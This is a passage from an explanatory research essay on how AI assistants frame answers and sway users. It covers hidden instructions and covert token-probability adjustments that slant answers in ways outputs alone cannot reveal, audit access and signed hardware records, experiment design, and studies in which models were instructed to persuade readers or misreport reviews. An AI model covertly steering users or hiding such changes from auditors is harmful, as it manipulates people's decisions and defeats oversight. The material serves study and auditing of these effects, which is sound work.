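Even a perfect crossed design can show only that the frame comes from the system rather than the user, not which part of the system produced it. People often try to infer that from the outputs. In the Washington Post's test, Grok gave many left-leaning answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Elon Musk's public view. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggested that someone had deliberately intervened in the model's output. This is possible, but the model could also have learned the position in training or taken it from a retrieved document.

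Several layers could produce the growth answer:

- **The weights.** These are the numbers a model acquires in training. The model may have absorbed the frame from writing about careers, or learned from human feedback that users like encouragement.
- **Hidden instructions.** A recruitment firm that runs the assistant might have told it to present job offers as opportunities.
- **Retrieval.** The system may have looked up articles about moving for work and found mostly recruiters' advice.
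- **Changes during generation.** Software can alter the model's internal activity or the probability of each word while the model is writing.

Hidden instructions alone can slant an answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs two answers to the same request, "Tell me about" a topic, one generated under a left-wing system prompt and the other under a right-wing one. The instructions to the judge describe the ideal pair as clearly different in emphasis, sourcing and tone, with no open advocacy.

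Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof that outputs alone cannot always identify the layer. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token *w* a probability *P*(*w*). Suppose that a company wants the probabilities to be *Q*(*w*) instead. The proof compares two ways of getting them:

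1. The company keeps the original model and runs software that multiplies each token's probability by *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*). The software can do this by adding log[*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)] to the raw score from which the model computes the probability.
2. The new probability is *P*(*w*) × *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*) = *Q*(*w*). This works as long as *Q* gives no probability to a token that *P* rules out.
3. Alternatively, the company uses a different model whose weights produce *Q*(*w*) directly, and runs no such software.
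4. Users receive text with the same probabilities either way, so no number of answers can show which system they are using.

Suppose a model starts its answer with the raise half the time and with the partner's job the other half. Software that multiplies the first probability by 1.4 and the second by 0.6 changes the split to 70% and 30%. A model trained to choose those openings 70% and 30% of the time would look the same.

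The paper is a theoretical preprint by a single author and reports no experiments. Camargo states that it does not establish that any major provider secretly steers answers this way. The proof covers only software that changes token probabilities, and the paper extends the conclusion by analogy to hidden instructions, retrieval and training. The proof also assumes that the software can make exactly the right adjustment in every context. A cruder program that always favoured certain words would probably make them more common in unrelated answers too, and an evaluator might notice. So the proof shows that outputs alone can't establish the cause with certainty, but some explanations can still be much more plausible than others.

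Collecting more answers does not solve the problem. Suppose that an assistant gave the growth answer to 50% of neutral messages last month, and an evaluator wants to know whether the share has risen to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power), the number of answers needed in each month is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90.3

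That means 91 answers per month, or 182 in total. Testing whether one assistant had changed 20 points more than another would take about twice as many answers from each assistant in each month. If the evaluator finds a rise, the company may have released a new model, rewritten its instructions, added a source of documents or changed the software that picks each word. Collecting more answers would measure the rise more precisely but would not identify its cause.

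To do that, the evaluator needs access to the system's parts:

| Possible source | Access that would test it |
|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the model to run with no hidden instructions, retrieval or other additions |
| A particular stage of training | Versions of the model saved before and after that stage |
| Hidden instructions | Their full text, and the ability to run the same system without them |
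| Retrieval | A log of the documents behind each answer, and the ability to replace them |
| Changes during generation | The code and settings, or the token probabilities with and without the changes |

Rerunning the system with one part removed uses the crossed design again, but varies the company's additions instead of the user's wording. Here too, the factors can interact. For instance, an instruction to be encouraging might produce the growth answer only in a model that already associates new jobs with progress. Removing the instruction or replacing the model would then each make the frame disappear, so it would be wrong to blame either alone.

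The developers' own accounts show why this access matters. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and reinforces this through the system prompt on Claude.ai. Businesses that build products on Claude do not have to follow the same standards of neutrality, so Anthropic's scores may not apply to those products. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, so its scores do not cover slants that come from retrieved pages.

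For companies that do not want to publish their code or instructions, Camargo proposes that secure hardware could produce a signed record of which model, settings and code were running at a given time, and that authorised auditors could compare it with what the company had declared. Auditors could then detect an unannounced change between an audit and ordinary use. To judge whether the declared instructions were fair, somebody would still have to read them and test their effect on the answers.

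## Designing an experiment that isolates one assumption

Even if an auditor traced the phrase "the stability you have now" to a hidden instruction, they would not know whether the phrase affects anyone's decision. To find out, a researcher has to give people answers that differ in the phrase's assumption that the user's situation is stable, and in as little else as possible. The growth and stability answers are unsuitable because they differ in the order of the facts, the advice and several assumptions.

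### Four versions of one sentence

Suppose that the participants all have a job and a partner, and imagine getting the same offer in the other city. A computer assigns each person at random to one of four groups, called arms. Everyone reads an answer that gives the same three facts in the same order and recommends nothing. Only the last sentence differs:

| Arm | Last sentence |
|---|---|
| Presupposed | Before you decide, compare the offer with the stability you have now. |
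| Asserted | You have stability now. Before you decide, compare the offer with it. |
| Left out | Before you decide, compare the offer with what you have now. |
| Rival presupposed | Before you decide, compare this step up with what you have now. |

The presupposed and asserted versions have 12 words each and give the reader the same information. The rival version takes it for granted that the new job would advance the reader's career. Suppose that 43% of the presupposed arm would take the job, 46% of the asserted arm, 50% of the left-out arm and 55% of the rival arm. These invented figures would give four estimates:

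| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposed and asserted | −3 points | The effect of taking stability for granted instead of stating it |
| Asserted and left out | −4 points | The effect of telling people that they have stability |
| Presupposed and left out | −7 points | Both effects together |
| Presupposed and rival | −12 points | The effect of making one assumption rather than the other |

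Researchers who used only the presupposed and left-out arms would find the 7-point difference and might attribute all of it to framing, a problem Leeper and Slothuus raised about research on emphasis. The asserted arm shows that 4 of those points come from added content and only 3 from the way the answer conveys it.

If the presupposed and asserted arms gave the same result, the assistant could still be steering people, because the assumption could have the same effect in either form. The asserted version could even have the larger effect, because it gives stability a sentence of its own. Researchers should therefore use a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction.

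As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared presupposed with asserted content in AI answers. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) examined false assumptions made by the user instead, and found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of them. In a closer study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants watched a video and then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in a survey or in conversation with a chatbot. In one condition, a language model also told participants that their answers were correct and elaborated on the false details. That condition combined misleading questions with open assertions, so it cannot separate their effects.

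Experiments without AI have produced mixed results on whether people believe presupposed claims more readily than asserted ones. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, used short videos and spoken sentences to test seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. All three groups accepted false information as true more often when a sentence presupposed it than when a sentence asserted it. *The weight of words*, a conference poster by Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), reported no such advantage. In that study, 200 people read stories on subjects such as the Nazca lines, the giant ancient drawings in Peru. They found the claim that the lines had served as a solar calendar about equally credible whether the text stated it outright or said that many were "not aware" of it. They rated claims presupposed with words such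 as "again" or "anymore" about 12 points less credible than assertions.

The two studies' results may differ because participants could check the claims in only one of them. Someone who has just watched a video can compare a sentence with it, but may do so less carefully when the sentence presupposes the false part. Few people can check a claim about the Nazca lines, so they may have little reason to prefer either form. Participants in the job experiment should therefore think about their own current jobs, because they couldn't know whether an imaginary user's life was stable.

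### Keeping everything else the same

The answers in every arm should match in their facts, length, tone and recommendation. Tone can affect beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. If the asserted version of the job answer sounded more confident than the presupposed version, confidence alone might explain a difference between the arms. Wu and colleagues counted the citations, separate facts and statistics in each answer, and recorded whether the answer used hedges such as "might" or definitive words such as "clearly". A researcher can run the same checks on the job answers.

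It is hard to change how a text presupposes something without also changing its content. In one of Peters and colleagues' versions, the Nazca lines "did not continue to serve as a solar calendar" after their makers had been driven away. The plain assertion did not include the makers' departure or the end of that use. This extra information may partly explain why people found some presupposed claims less credible.

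Even when a model writes all the versions, they can differ in more than the one assumption being tested. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that changing one concept in a model's instructions can change others that tend to occur with it. For example, a model told to assume stability might also mention savings or sound more cautious. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had GPT-4o explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had similar average lengths and reading levels, but the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. The researchers acknowledged that they had not varied persuasiveness alone.

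The study did keep the predictions the same, by leaving out the 5 of 116 cases in which GPT-4o's prediction changed with the style. The job experiment needs a similar rule for answers that recommend taking or refusing the offer. It is safer still to have the model write the body of each answer once and then change only the critical sentence by hand.

Raters who know neither the hypothesis nor which arm an answer belongs to can check the result. They read the answers in random order, list the facts in each, rate its warmth and confidence, and note any explicit recommendation. Their responses should be nearly the same for every arm. They also record whether each answer states that the reader has stability, takes it for granted, or does neither. The arms should differ on this last question.

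With only a few raters, a real difference in tone could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference is tolerable, such as 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger. Raters may also feel the presupposed version favours staying, even though it recommends nothing. That impression may be the framing effect itself, so the researcher should not keep rewriting the answer until raters stop reporting it.

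### Why one text per arm is not enough

Even if the four sentences passed these checks, an experiment that used only them could not separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the particular wording. People might respond differently to the asserted version because "compare the offer with it" sounds awkward. Psychologists call this the stimulus-sampling problem. Wells and Windschitl argued in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) that such an experiment has an effective sample size of one, however many people take part. They compared it to testing whether people with longer first names seem more intelligent by using only the names Fred and Mirajoul.

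Their main evidence comes from research on whether people find child witnesses less credible than adult ones. Studies that used only one or two witnesses of each age had produced contradictory results. Wells and other colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and found that credibility varied much more within age groups than between them. The earlier studies had mostly compared one particular child with one particular adult.

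Recruiting more people does not remove this problem. Suppose that each arm has *n* people and *k* unrelated texts. People's responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the average responses to different texts in the same arm have a standard deviation of *τ*. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then:

√(2/*n* + 2*τ*²/*k*)

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same. With 1,600 people per arm and *τ* = 0.1, the standard error is 0.146 with one text per arm and 0.041 with 50. A researcher who ignored the differences between texts would calculate 0.035 in both cases. Even if the assumption had no effect on average, they would report a significant difference about 63% of the time with one text per arm and about 9% with 50. An analysis that treats the texts as a random sample brings the rate back to the intended 5%.

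The same answer can appear in all four arms with only the critical sentence changed, so that differences in the rest of the text largely cancel out. But the assumption may matter more in some answers than in others, and a model can answer the same question in many ways. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses to each. Differences between responses from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variation in originality and 33.7% of the variation in the number of ideas. Advice about a job may vary less, but a single answer could still be unusual.

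The researcher could collect 50 answers to the user's message, edit them so that they contain the same facts, and make four versions of each. The critical wording should also vary between answers, because if every text used "the stability you have now", the experiment would mainly measure the effect of that phrase. Some answers might say "before you give up your settled life" and others "the security you already have", with a matching assertion for each.

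Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten well-chosen texts can often be enough, and that researchers should report the effect of each one instead of only the average. He reanalysed a study in which people read 20 pairs of stories about someone's secret and judged whether it was acceptable to reveal it. On average, people judged it more acceptable to reveal an intentional act than an unintentional one, but nearly half of the pairs did not show this. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suggests that readers may have wanted to get help for the man who did it on purpose, an alternative explanation that the average alone would have hidden.

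With 1,600 people per arm, using 50 texts would leave only 32 readers for each version, and the standard error of each text's effect would be 0.25. Using ten texts would reduce it to 0.11, making an unusually influential wording easier to spot. Ten carefully matched texts are therefore a sensible choice for studying how presuppositions work, but a claim about how an assistant's answers usually affect people requires a larger sample of those answers.

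### What to ask the participants

Each outcome gives different information about the effect:

| Outcome | Question | What a difference between arms would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Would you take the job? | The assumption can change a decision |
| Attitude | How good an idea is it, from 0 to 100? | People lean more one way, even if their choice is the same |
| Weights | How would you divide 100 points of importance among pay, career, security and your partner's work? | Some considerations count for more |
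| Stated reasons | Why did you choose as you did? | Different considerations come to mind, or people repeat the assumption as a fact |
| Memory | Did the answer state that you have stability, suggest it or neither? | People noticed or remembered the assumption more in one arm |

Measures of choice and attitude can give different results. Wu and colleagues found that highly confident answers moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position but were less likely to make them switch sides. They also asked participants what position the AI had taken, and found that when people moved away from that position, it was often because they had misunderstood it. The job experiment could include a similar question about which option the answer seemed to favour.

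The researcher should also ask people how secure they think their present job is, because the weights-and-values model requires distinguishing a change in what people believe from a change in how much weight they give that belief.

If presupposed information attracts little attention, as *Recalling presupposed information* (2023) argues, people in the presupposed arm might come to see their jobs as more secure without remembering that the answer suggested it. Asking about stability brings it to mind, so the researcher should ask about the choice first and memory last.

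### How many people the experiment needs

The number of people needed in each arm depends on the standardised effect, *d*. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, it is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people:

| Standardised effect | People per arm | Total for four arms |
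|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | About 123 | About 490 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | About 6,400 |
| 0.034 | About 13,800 | About 55,000 |

In the invented results, the presupposed and asserted arms differed by 3 percentage points. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice is about 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided, so the standardised effect is 0.06. Detecting it would take about 4,400 people per arm, whereas detecting the 12-point difference from the rival arm would take only about 280. An experiment could be large enough to show that the choice of assumption matters but far too small to show whether it matters that the assumption is presupposed rather than asserted.

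The rule also helps in judging published results. Marusich and colleagues found that the style of explanation made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. With 80 participants in each of four conditions, their study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.45, but it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

A pre-test can reduce the number of participants needed. Participants rate the offer before they read the answer, and the analysis adjusts their later ratings for the earlier ones. If the two sets of ratings correlate at *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 reduces 1,600 people per arm to about 820, and 13,800 to about 7,000. Subtracting each person's first rating from the second is less efficient because it multiplies the number by 2(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.4, the experiment would then need 20% more people than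 with no pre-test.

A pre-test can influence people by making them think about the decision. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked people only for their initial position on a policy, to avoid prompting them to reflect too early. The pre-test in the job experiment could likewise ask for one overall rating, with questions about security and career coming later. A pre-test also does not reduce the variation between texts, so it cannot make up for using too few of them.

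### When users can reply

In a real conversation, the assumption can affect what the user says next. Someone who has read about "the stability you have now" may ask how to protect it, and the assistant will then write more about stability. By the third answer, two people who started in different arms may be discussing different subjects. The researcher can no longer hold the facts constant across arms, so the experiment estimates the total effect of the opening assumption, including its effects on the rest of the conversation.

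Comparing only the conversations that stayed on the same subject or lasted equally long would be a mistake. The assumption may have affected both subject and length, so the people left in each arm might no longer be comparable. Suppose an assumption has no effect on anyone's choice. Each arm has 500 people who lean towards moving, 80% of whom would take the job, and 500 who lean towards staying, 20% of whom would. Overall, half the people in each arm would take the job.

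Suppose 200 of the people who lean towards moving find the presupposed version irritating and leave the conversation. If the researcher drops them, the share who accept in that arm becomes (300 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2) / 800, or 42.5%. Although the assumption changed nobody's mind, it appears to have reduced acceptance by 7.5 points.

The researcher should therefore compare people by the condition the computer assigned them to, ask everyone for a final choice, including those who left early, and report how many people in each condition could not be reached. Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people, analysed the 1,173 whose discussion groups finished, and found no significant difference in dropout between conditions. This is reassuring, but the kinds of people who dropped out could still differ between conditions. An eight-week field experiment also gives people many more opportunities to drop out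 or switch to another assistant.

### Telling steering from learning

A user who changes their mind after talking to an assistant may have learned something or just had time to think. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and help them examine their own views on a policy. Others wrote down their thoughts or watched an irrelevant video, and then everyone joined a group discussion. Opinions changed after the reflection among those who used the chatbot, and after the discussion among the others. Frantzi and colleagues found that instructing a chatbot to be neutral does not guarantee a neutral effect, but a change of opinion alone is not evidence that the chatbot steered people.

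A fifth arm with balanced information can help. Its answer gives the same three facts and ends: "Before you decide, find out how secure your present job is and where the new one could lead." It mentions both considerations and takes neither stability nor advancement for granted. Suppose that 58% of people in every arm say they would take the job before they read anything, and that 48% of the balanced arm say so afterwards:

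| Arm | After the answer | Change from before | Difference from balanced arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability presupposed | 43% | −15 points | −5 points |
| Balanced information | 48% | −10 points | 0 |
| Step up presupposed | 55% | −3 points | +7 points |

Comparing each arm with the balanced arm gives a better estimate of what each assumption did than looking at the change within an arm alone. The share of people who would take the job fell by 10 points in the balanced arm, probably because they thought properly about the rent and their partner's work. It also fell among people who read the answer that called the job a "step up", which alone would suggest that this answer steered them towards staying, but more of them would take the job than readers of the balanced answer.

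To estimate how much an assistant steers its users overall, the researcher also needs to know how often it makes each assumption. Suppose it takes stability for granted in 60% of its answers to neutral questions and calls the job a step up in 10%, while the rest have the same effect as the balanced answer. Its average effect is then 0.6 × (−5) + 0.1 × 7 = −2.3 points. An assistant that made the two assumptions equally often would have a positive average effect (+1 point if each appeared in half of its answers), because the "step up" effect is larger.

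Someone might object that the balanced answer, which serves as the baseline, should have said more about the partner. A further test depends less on the choice of baseline. Before reading the answer, participants say how likely they are to keep their present job for the next two years. If they learn from the answer, thinking about job security should make those with secure jobs more inclined to stay and those who expect to be laid off more inclined to leave. If the phrase "the stability you have now" makes both groups more inclined to stay, those who expect to be laid off are responding to an assumption that is false for them.

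This test needs a large sample. If the two groups are the same size, detecting a difference between their effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 6,400 people per arm.

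## What readers of AI-written summaries did

Nobody has yet run the job experiment, but researchers have measured what people think, or say they would do, after reading AI-written text about history, health, products and disputed claims. In the four experiments below, participants read fixed texts and could not reply. Each experiment used a different baseline, so comparing their effect sizes does not show which frame was stronger.

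### Two historical events, each told four ways

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the slant of a historical account changes readers' opinions. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans short summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

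Each participant read both summaries in one of four versions, chosen at random. One version came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the other three, which were factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

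| Version | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Standardised effect | Groups in which the effect was significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | None separately |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Conservatives |

All three differences were significant in the full sample, but they are small. A shift of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest did not move. The scores of 3.47 and 3.57 are both about halfway between a moderate stance and a somewhat liberal one, although Shu and colleagues describe the default text as shifting readers from the first towards the second.

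The liberal text moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative text moved conservatives by 0.17 points, and a further analysis found strong evidence that it had no effect on liberals. Resistance to opposing views does not explain this difference alone, because the liberal text also moved conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the texts themselves may be the cause, because an instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with the model's own leanings.

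The default text matters most for steering because nobody had asked for a slant, but the evidence for its effect is the weakest of the three. Having an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 requires about 800 people per arm, and this study had about 480 if the arms were equal. Studies too small to detect an effect reliably tend to overestimate it when they do find it. The small sample could also explain why the effect was not significant in any one political group. However, the same further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with a real overall effect of 0.10.

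Having only two events adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that each version used one text per event, and that the effects of different texts of the same kind varied by 0.1 standard deviations. The formula for stimulus sampling then gives a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.065, and an effect of 0.14 would no longer be significant. The results were similar for each event, which is somewhat reassuring, but both events were left-wing protests, so a sympathetic account of either would tend to make readers more liberal. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries also had a liberal frame for events such as anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, but they did not test those summaries on readers.

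GPT-4o dates from 2024, and other models may lean less, more or in the other direction. The experiment therefore gives one example of a default frame that probably influenced readers, but little evidence of how often current assistants do the same.

Using Wikipedia as the baseline also limits the conclusion, because Wikipedia has its own frame. A gap of 0.10 could mean that GPT-4o leaned towards the liberal side, that Wikipedia leaned the other way, or some of each. The default text's lean would be only half as large if measured from the midpoint between the results for the liberal and conservative texts, about 3.52, but that midpoint isn't neutral either, because one instruction may have produced a stronger slant than the other. The gap of 0.31 between the liberal and conservative texts does not depend on Wikipedia.

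Wikipedia is still a reasonable baseline, because many people who ask a chatbot about a strike in 1919 would otherwise have read it, and the experiment estimates the effect of that switch. The experiment cannot show whether either text changed readers' earlier opinions, because everyone in the comparison read a summary.

### A summary among the search results

People also read AI summaries they didn't ask for, because search engines place them above the results. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of American adults said they referred to AI summaries when searching online. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such summaries on 2,004 American adults, using mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

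Every page on a topic had the same 12 results, in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote each summary from the 12 results, under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

Participants then rated the practice in question, such as drinking raw milk, on three six-point scales (for example, from harmful to beneficial). They also said how likely they were to do it themselves and whether they supported a policy to restrict it. The table gives the differences from the page without a summary in scale points, with the standardised effects in brackets:

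| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy view | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

The researchers appear to have reversed the policy scores, so that a negative number means more support for restrictions.

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. A joint test of both kinds of summary supports this, but the benefit summaries had a clear effect only on attitudes. The difference in strength between the two kinds was not statistically significant for any outcome, so the results do not show that warnings work better than promises.

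Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations for harm summaries and 0.10 for benefit summaries. Only the increase for harm summaries was statistically significant on its own. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views. However, the study had about 400 people in each condition and was designed to detect effects of at least 0.20 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects half that size.

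The averages may understate the effect on people who read the summaries. About 1,200 of the 1,608 people whose pages had a summary rated its usefulness, and the researchers asked for this rating only from those who said they had noticed and read it. If the rest were unaffected, the effect on readers was about a third larger than the table indicates. This correction is rough because some people may have misremembered what they read.

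Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic, and of people who trusted AI in general. Harm summaries did not consistently show this pattern. People reported their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary could have changed how familiar they felt. Familiarity and trust also correlate with other differences between people, such as education, which could explain the pattern.

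The main weakness is that the researchers chose the slant. They tested what a one-sided summary can do, such as one that gives only the benefits of raw milk, but real search engines may usually write more balanced ones. Some of the material also contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the study did not test selective emphasis of true facts alone. Participants also looked at a static page on an assigned topic, whereas people who search for themselves choose the question, can open the results, and often already have an opinion.

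### When a summary makes a bad review sound good

The largest effect comes from the purchase experiment that Alessa and colleagues added after a peer reviewer objected that they had never tested whether altered summaries affect people's decisions. They recruited 70 people to read either customers' original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI-written summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review.

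The figures, rounded to 84% and 52%, differ by 32 percentage points. The abstract of the paper by Alessa and colleagues and the UC San Diego press release both say that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but a 32% increase on 52.3% would give only about 69%. People were actually about 60% more likely to buy.

Participants also said they would pay 4.5% more after reading a summary, which is $1.80 on a $40 headset. Perhaps people judge a fair price mostly by what similar products cost, so a good review has more effect on whether they want the product than on how much they would pay. Participants were not spending real money, and 52% is a high share of buyers for products with neutral or negative reviews.

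The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 700 purchase decisions, or about ten per person. The test treats these decisions as independent, although some people say yes to almost everything. Even if each person's ten answers were only as informative as one, the value would still be about 7.8, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.5% of the time. The small number of participants is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

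The researchers' choice of summaries matters more. Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had used cases in which the model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. UC San Diego similarly describes the examples as "extreme framing changes". Live Science instead says that the reviews had very positive or very negative conclusions, but the researchers' own description is more specific.

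The result is compatible with an observation by Alessa and colleagues, in the July version of the paper, that models tend to play down positive sentiment in product reviews. Less enthusiastic summaries should discourage buyers, but the observation describes all the summaries, and the experiment used a small selection of them. For each of the four models in that version, only about 4% of the Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive, while between 6% and 21% turned a positive review neutral.

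Both findings can be true, because summaries that make a product sound better than the customer thought can greatly increase people's willingness to buy it, but these models rarely wrote such summaries. If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. The more common shift from positive to neutral might cancel or outweigh that increase. Nobody tested the effect of that shift on buyers, so it is unknown whether the summaries raise or lower purchases on average.

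Other systems may have the opposite bias. Quan and Shen describe a positivity bias in AI-written summaries of consumer reviews. If a company's summaries often had that bias, the purchase experiment would be a better guide to how they affect its customers.

### How much detail, and how sure it sounds

Wu and colleagues varied the detail and confidence of AI answers and compared the answers with each other, without an outside text as a baseline. The 304 participants judged factual claims and matters of opinion by rating their belief from 0% to 100%, reading an AI answer, and rating their belief again. Each participant saw all six styles of answer, which combined little or much supporting detail with low, medium or high confidence.

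One answer about the 2016 Summer Olympics said the location "might be Rio de Janeiro" and cited an encyclopedia. On matters of opinion, the AI was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's initial view, so the results don't depend on whether participants already agreed with the AI.

The researchers measured two kinds of change. A belief switch meant crossing the middle of the scale, and a belief shift was the distance moved towards or away from the AI's position. In the job offer example, a user who goes from 45% to 55% in favour of accepting has switched sides, while one who goes from 10% to 45% has shifted much further but would still turn the job down. The scale did not allow an answer of exactly 50%, so undecided people had to pick a side, and some switches probably mean little.

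Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone had the most effect overall. Very confident answers made fewer people switch sides. This may be because a confident tone reassures people who already agree and makes opponents suspicious, but the experiment does not establish this. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it sounded unsure.

Each participant saw all six styles, so they may have noticed the contrast between hesitant and confident answers. Users whose assistant always has the same tone might pay less attention to tone. Every style included an answer, so the experiment compares the styles but doesn't show how much people would have changed their ratings by thinking again without seeing an answer.

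### Which comparisons isolate a frame

All four experiments randomly varied what people read, so they can show that one text had a different effect from another. Whether the frame caused the difference depends on what else changed:

| Comparison | Facts available to both groups | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Search summary at the top or in the middle | The same | Position |
| Benefit summary or harm summary | The same 12 results | Which results the summary repeated |
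| Confident answer or hesitant answer | Intended to be the same | Tone, and how reliable the answer claimed to be |
| Detailed answer or brief answer | Different | Number of facts, sources and statistics |
| GPT-4o or Wikipedia | Accurate in both, but not matched | Selection of facts, wording and style |
| Positive summary or original review | Different | The customer's verdict, the length and the details left out |

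Only the position of the search summary comes close to isolating a frame, because both groups had the same words on the page. It also produced some of the smallest effects. But people may not get as far as a summary in the middle of a page, so a weaker effect there could mean that fewer people read it, not that its points were less salient to those who did.

Comparing benefit and harm summaries is a good test of emphasis in one respect, because the summaries added nothing that was missing from the results. But participants may not have read everything on the page. Xu and colleagues found that participants spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one, and took this as a sign of equal attention. Pages with a summary had about 100 more words, however, so their readers must have read faster or skipped more of the results. If they skipped the results that disagreed with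 the summary, readers of benefit summaries and readers of harm summaries ended up with different information.

Tone is also hard to separate from content. The word "might" signals weaker evidence, so a reader who gives less weight to an answer that uses it is responding sensibly. The experiment on detail clearly changes content, since adding a statistic gives people a new reason to believe the claim.

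The two experiments with the most striking headlines are the furthest from isolating the effect of framing. In one, GPT-4o and Wikipedia could both be accurate while mentioning different grievances of the strikers, and readers who learned of more grievances had more reason to approve of strikes. Calling the purchase experiment a test of framing stretches the term, because the summary misreported the customer's opinion and so gave false information to shoppers who trusted it.

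The purchase experiment would have been much more informative with a third group, who read summaries that were as short and fluent as the others but kept the customer's original verdict. If 55% of this group said they would buy, the change of verdict would explain nearly all of the increase. If 80% did, the increase would come mostly from the summaries being shorter and easier to read, and correcting their sentiment would do little to change what people buy.

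## What users of live assistants did, and whether they noticed

Besides reading an assistant's answers, people argue with it, let it finish their sentences and ask it to choose things for them. Each of these gives a slanted system another way to influence them. In the experiments below, people used working systems that researchers had usually instructed to lean a particular way, so the results mainly show what deliberate steering can do.

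### When the assistant finishes the sentence

Suppose the user with the job offer is writing to a friend and types "I've been thinking about the move, and". The assistant suggests "it feels like the right time for the next step". The user accepts the suggestion by pressing a key, and the assistant's assumption becomes part of the user's message.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, called this kind of influence latent persuasion. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

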